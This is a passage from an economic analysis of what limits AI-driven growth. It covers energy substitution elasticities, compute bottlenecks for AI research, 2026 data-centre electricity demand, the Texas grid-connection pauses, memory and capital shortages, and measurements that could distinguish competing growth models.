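Researchers also disagree about which way the estimates are biased. Koetse and colleagues found elasticities 0.38 higher in studies that allowed technology to save one input more than another. Inoue and colleagues argue that ignoring such changes makes the elasticity look too high, and their method, which tries to remove this bias, gives values well below 1. There is good evidence that energy is hard to replace within a few years, but the evidence over several decades is too weak to show whether a meaningful ceiling exists.

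### Research that saves energy

Hassler and colleagues explain the gap between the short and long run by adding research to their model. Companies in the model can work on saving energy or on saving capital and labour, and they choose to save energy when it is expensive. Energy-saving technology improved by 2.5% a year after the 1973 oil shock, compared with 0.1% before. Progress in saving capital and labour slowed at about the same time, which suggests that some research shifted from saving these to saving energy.

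Without this shift in research, fossil energy's share of costs in the model would eventually approach 100%, as in the fixed-energy calculation. With it, the share settles at around 7%, and consumption keeps growing by about 1.9% a year. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) also found fairly stable cost shares in a global version of the model.

Intelligence can therefore increase A, but output soon reaches the ceiling. It can also reduce the energy needed per unit of output, which raises the ceiling. This second effect is the important one in a long takeoff.

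But the model sets no physical limit on energy saving. To produce 1,000 times as much from a constant flow of sunlight, with energy's share of costs stable, an economy would have to cut the energy used per unit of output about a thousandfold. Murphy's estimates for engines and heating rule that out unless most of the value comes from computation or other activities that use little energy.

Growth also depends on how fast energy efficiency improves, and at 2.5% a year, efficiency takes about 28 years to double. AI would presumably speed up energy-saving research along with everything else. If it didn't, growth would hit the short-run ceiling almost immediately. Better designs would also spread much faster than they did after 1973, because in an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all equipment is less than a year old.

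### Research compute and research labour

AI research has a similar problem. AI systems could greatly increase research labour, but testing ideas still requires chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires the usual condition, an r above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

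They obtained two very different results:

- **Raw compute: 2.58.** Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of spending rose. Labour and compute therefore look like good substitutes.
- **Experiments close to the size of the largest models: −0.10.** This is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. More researchers would then achieve nothing without more experiments.

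Better algorithms do not relieve the second kind of shortage. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the largest model more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same.

The data do little to settle the argument. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant throughout the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

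Later work leaves it open. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks, and Tadepalli leaves its role to future research.

Smarter researchers might also need fewer large experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run 1,000 small tests with the resources needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu include this factor but hold it constant. An AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests would raise the ceiling, just as an engineer does by saving energy.

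### From small changes to very large ones

Economists assume a constant elasticity for convenience and fit it to historical data in which energy's share of costs mostly stayed below 10%. In the fixed-energy calculation, a 100-fold rise in A raises that share to 84% and the price of energy to 282 times today's. No country has experienced anything similar, so these figures extrapolate far beyond the data.

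The true elasticity could fall as savings accumulate, because the easiest ones, such as insulating a building or replacing old lamps, come first. Intelligence cannot lower the physical minimum of energy that a process such as aluminium smelting needs. As a process nears that minimum, further spending saves less and less, and at the minimum the elasticity for that process is zero.

It could also rise, because past estimates mostly describe choices among existing methods and products. A price 282 times higher would give people strong reasons to develop new ones, and AI might find them quickly. The low annual estimates are therefore a poor guide to what an economy full of AI engineers could do in ten years.

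Automation would also change what the elasticity measures. In the historical data, the labour that replaces energy is human, and people need food whether or not they work, but AI workers need electricity to run. By Binder's figures, an AI workforce 100 times the size of America's would use 1.5 terawatts, nearly half of the world's present electricity. A and E would no longer be separate inputs, and an economy with a fixed energy supply would have to divide it between AI workers and other uses, such as furnaces.

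## Which inputs limit AI growth in 2026, and what would tell the models apart

AI would have to grow a great deal before it competed with furnaces for the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) estimates that data centres used 416 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world total. These figures include data centres that only store files or run websites. Data centres built mainly for AI used about 150 of the 485 terawatt-hours, 50% more than in 2024.

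Spencer and Singh project 945 terawatt-hours for all data centres in 2030, including 465 for AI. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the total to 1,000 and attributes about 75% of the increase to AI sites, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That implies roughly 540 terawatt-hours for AI.

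If the compute trend continues and AI's energy use grows 1.9-fold a year from 200 terawatt-hours in 2026, it would reach 2,600 in 2030, nearly five times the IEA's figure. The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so its lower figure mostly reflects doubts about supply.

### Waiting for a connection

AI developers lack enough power at a particular site by a particular date, but the world is not running out of electricity for AI. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030.

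| What a project needs | Typical wait or construction time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Renewable power plant | 1 to 5 years |
| New chip factory | About 2 years |

Renewable plants take about as long to build as some very large data centres, but transmission work can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

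Some developers avoid the grid by burning gas on site. Spencer and Singh calculate that a reliable supply then needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. About a fifth of the American projects that plan to generate power this way have started clearing land or building. Turbines are scarce too, so generating on site may not save much time.

Developers can afford such waste because electricity is a small part of their costs. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year over five years. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $700 a year per kilowatt, about 7% to 8% of the combined cost. If finished chips sat idle for a year without power, the loss would equal 11 to 14 years of electricity bills.

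The largest sites have grown quickly despite the queues. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose estimated capacity rose tenfold in 24 months to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. Some of the new capacity is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 618 megawatts for those six. If the last two buildings use as much power each, the full site would draw about 820 megawatts, close to the roughly 950 megawatts of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking.

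### The Texas queue

Texas shows why requests for power are a poor guide to future demand. In December 2024, large users had asked the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for about 63 gigawatts of connections. By January 2026, the total was over 230 gigawatts. It had doubled again by August, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026).

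That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Much of the queue is projects that nobody will build, so fitting a curve to it would exaggerate future demand and predict an energy crisis within a few years. Kern quotes the chair of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A state law now requires applicants to prove they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

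On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections until ERCOT had audited the queue. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

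On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. His order had no fixed end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The regulator returned to normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November, before ERCOT's 10 December target for its audit reports. Kern adds that the incoming governor has promised to impose her own pause after she takes office in January.

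No physical shortage caused either pause, so a growth model should treat them as delays. Such delays matter a great deal to a company trying to double its computing power every year, but they aren't evidence of how much energy Texas could eventually produce. Repeated pauses could still slow growth for years, particularly if other states copied them.

### Memory, helium and money

Chips limit AI growth more directly in 2026. AI processors need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. According to Spencer and Singh, memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. They expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027. The November outlook is no more optimistic, and adds that shortages of chip packaging and power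 equipment will persist in the coming years.

Current memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Running at full power all year, those servers would use about 220 terawatt-hours. The compute trend requires AI's electricity use to rise by 180 terawatt-hours in 2027, which is within that limit, and by about 340 in 2028. The trend can therefore continue through 2028 only if memory production grows by at least half, and new factories take about two years to open.

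Helium is a smaller bottleneck. Chipmakers use it to cool their equipment and keep it clean, and nothing else works as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants and disrupted shipping. Chipmakers have kept producing with stockpiles and other supply contracts. Helium would barely show up in an input-output table because chipmakers spend so little on it, yet a long interruption could stop chip production. This weakens any argument that a bottleneck must be minor because its share of costs is small.

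Money may limit AI growth before memory does. Spencer and Singh report that the largest data centre companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. If all of it went into AI data centres, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, it would pay for 14 to 18 gigawatts, which is less than the memory supply allows. The spending will absorb almost all the cash these companies earn, so they have begun to borrow heavily.

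If power use kept growing 1.9-fold a year and the cost per kilowatt stayed the same, annual investment would have to reach about $9 trillion in 2030. The IEA expects about $4 trillion in total by then. Lenders would have to believe that AI revenue was about to grow enormously, and some investors are already doubtful. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund holding shares in newer cloud computing companies had fallen more than 43% in 2026.

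According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, AI has not raised the value of energy companies in general, but the share prices of companies that make turbines and electrical equipment have followed AI much more closely. Investors evidently expect this equipment, but not energy, to be scarce for some time.

### Gains that need no extra power

Spencer and Singh estimate that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The best chips improve their performance per watt by only 30% to 40% a year, so the remaining seven- or eightfold gain must come from better software, smaller models and fuller use of the hardware.

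Companies have used much of this saving to run more demanding tasks. A median text request to Google's Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours, but generating video or running an AI agent on a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text request. Major AI developers still reported a fivefold rise in revenue over roughly the period in which AI data centres increased their electricity use by 50%, which suggests that revenue per kilowatt-hour more than tripled. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of companies.

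Doing an old task with less computation is different from improving the best system on fixed hardware. China offers a partial test of the second, because its AI developers cannot buy the most advanced chips and have concentrated on saving computation. The capabilities of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many researchers, but Spencer and Singh still consider the United States the leader at the frontier. Better software seems to have made up for only part of the chip shortage. Even this may overstate the contribution of software, because Chinese developers can also learn from American models.

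The case for a software explosion relies more on what AI companies report about their own research. Binder observes that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and Anthropic reports large gains in productivity and pace. Such reports are hard to check, and the companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Their computing power was also growing, so none of these reports shows what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed set of chips.

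### One case in all three models

The table shows what happens in each kind of model if AI and robots can do every human job from year 0. All numbers are multiples of the year 0 level.

| Model and quantity | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resource-throughput** | | | | |
| AI capability | Human level | Human level | Human level | Technology stays fixed |
| Physical output | Under 1.2 | Under 1.7 | 9 to 21 | Output rises in step with electricity |
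| Electricity use | Under 1.2 | Under 1.7 | 9 to 21 | First doubling takes four years, second takes two |
| **Compute-based** | | | | |
| Effective compute | 5 to 7 | 37 to 74,000 | 1,200 to 10^13 | Chips stay fixed; r is 0.8 or 1.2 |
| Output | At most 6 | At most 6 | At most 6 | No additional physical capital |
| AI's electricity use | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same chips run better software |
| **Economic growth** | | | | |
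| AI capability | Human level | Human level | Human level | AI replaces workers but finds no new ideas |
| GDP | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.6 to 3.6 | 5 to 74 | Growth of 18% a year, or a continuous rate of 0.43 |
| Energy use | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 2.6 to 12 | Energy grows 0.58% for each 1% of GDP |

The resource-throughput figures follow Binder's account of the transition. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, by which time factories are producing tens of millions of robots. After that, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, which gives the 21 in the last column. The 9 comes from assuming that the economy has to give up fossil fuels after year 6 and then doubles only about every 40 months.

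The compute-based model starts with software improving sixfold each year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. The ranges depend on r, the return to research effort. At an r of 1.2, the formula goes to infinity after about three and a half years, so the table uses 13 orders of magnitude instead, Forethought's middle estimate of how far software could improve. The limit on output is Davidson's guess at how much unlimited cognitive work could raise GDP without more machines and buildings.

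In the economic growth model, the low figures use a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh, cited by Spencer and Singh, in which human-level AI brings growth of 18% a year. The high figures use the earlier example of a machine worker that costs $10,000, with a quarter of output reinvested. Neither includes energy, so the last row applies the average relationship between energy use and GDP growth since 2000. Over that period, energy use has grown by 1.9% a year and GDP by 3.3%. An economy that was mostly building factories would need more energy than this relationship implies.

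The economic model grows faster than Binder's in the first three years because it treats capital as a single quantity, so restaurants and offices can become robot factories instantly. By year 10, Binder's economy has overtaken the low case but has fallen further behind the high one, mostly because its first two doublings take six years. The figures are not quite comparable, since Binder counts physical goods instead of GDP, arguing that automation would change prices too much for GDP to be meaningful.

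The software results barely differ after one year but differ nearly tenfold by the end of the second. They also leave out the immediate boost to software progress that replacing every researcher with AI would probably bring, and the chips that companies would keep buying. At the recent pace, more chips and better software together would raise effective compute 30-fold in one year and 27,000-fold in three. An explosion on fixed chips with an r of 1.2 would not overtake that growth until late in the third year, so an outsider watching the frontier could easily miss its beginning.

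### Measurements that would separate the models

An AI company could test the software model directly by setting aside a cluster with a fixed power supply and using it to train the best system it could every six months. The company would also have to fix the computing power available for experiments, or gains from extra hardware would be counted as software progress. If each doubling of efficiency came sooner than the last, with no more chips or staff, r would be above 1. If the gains shrank, progress at the frontier would depend on getting more compute. The test would not bear on Binder's estimate of how fast factories can reproduce, because he holds technology fixed.

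By 2028, AI's electricity use should show whether growth is closer to the compute trend or the IEA's projection. The trend implies about 720 terawatt-hours that year, while steady growth towards the IEA's 2030 figure implies about 320. Use near 720 would mean that suppliers had overcome the shortages of memory and equipment. Low use could result from those shortages, weak demand or very efficient software. Memory prices would help distinguish shortages from weak demand, since they should stay high if supply is the problem and fall if demand is.

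Energy's share of AI costs would also help tell the models apart, because it should rise if energy becomes the scarce input and little else can replace it. At present construction costs, electricity would have to cost about a dollar per kilowatt-hour to make up half the cost of running an AI data centre, and prices are nowhere near that. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA has found no clear relationship so far between growth in data centres and electricity prices. Memory prices, by contrast, have risen tenfold because of a binding shortage. If electricity prices near data centres rose similarly and stayed high after new power lines had opened, the resource-throughput models would become a better guide to AI progress itself.

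A five-year wait for a gas turbine is probably mostly a queue for a place in the factory, and such queues grow when orders surge, as turbine orders did in 2025, rising by 70%. The time from breaking ground to full production is more informative than this wait, for power plants and chip factories alike. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could plausibly finish a factory in three to six months, so its capital would sit unused for two to three months on average. A chip factory that takes two years to build ties up its capital for about a year. If all capital in an economy waited three months, a growth rate of 1 a year would fall to 0.82, but if all of it waited a year, the rate would fall to 0.57. If AI took over factory design and construction but build times stayed the same, an industrial explosion would be slower than Binder expects. If build times fell to a few months, construction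 would slow it much less.

Humanoid robots for industry still cost at least $100,000, according to Spencer and Singh, although some makers aim for $20,000 to $30,000. Binder assumes $30,000, and notes that Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. Some robots run for only one to two hours on a charge. But even if charging kept a $100,000 robot idle half the time, it would pay for itself in about nine months by doing $30 of work for each hour it ran, so price is not the main obstacle.

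If such robots could do the work, companies would be buying them in huge numbers. Factories installed about 550,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2024, and annual installations have been roughly steady. An industrial explosion would require robot production to double every year or so, with robots doing a growing share of the work in robot factories. If robots became cheaper without that change, it would be ordinary progress in manufacturing.

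If growth accelerates, energy statistics would help show what kind of growth it is. Spencer and Singh use estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could make world GDP 1.3% to 3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. They calculate that energy use would then be only 0.9% to 2.6% higher, because much of the gain would be in services. In Binder's model economy, energy and output rise together. If GDP grew by 10% a year, energy growth of 2% would point to better software and services, while energy growth of 10% would suggest that machines had begun to build more machines.
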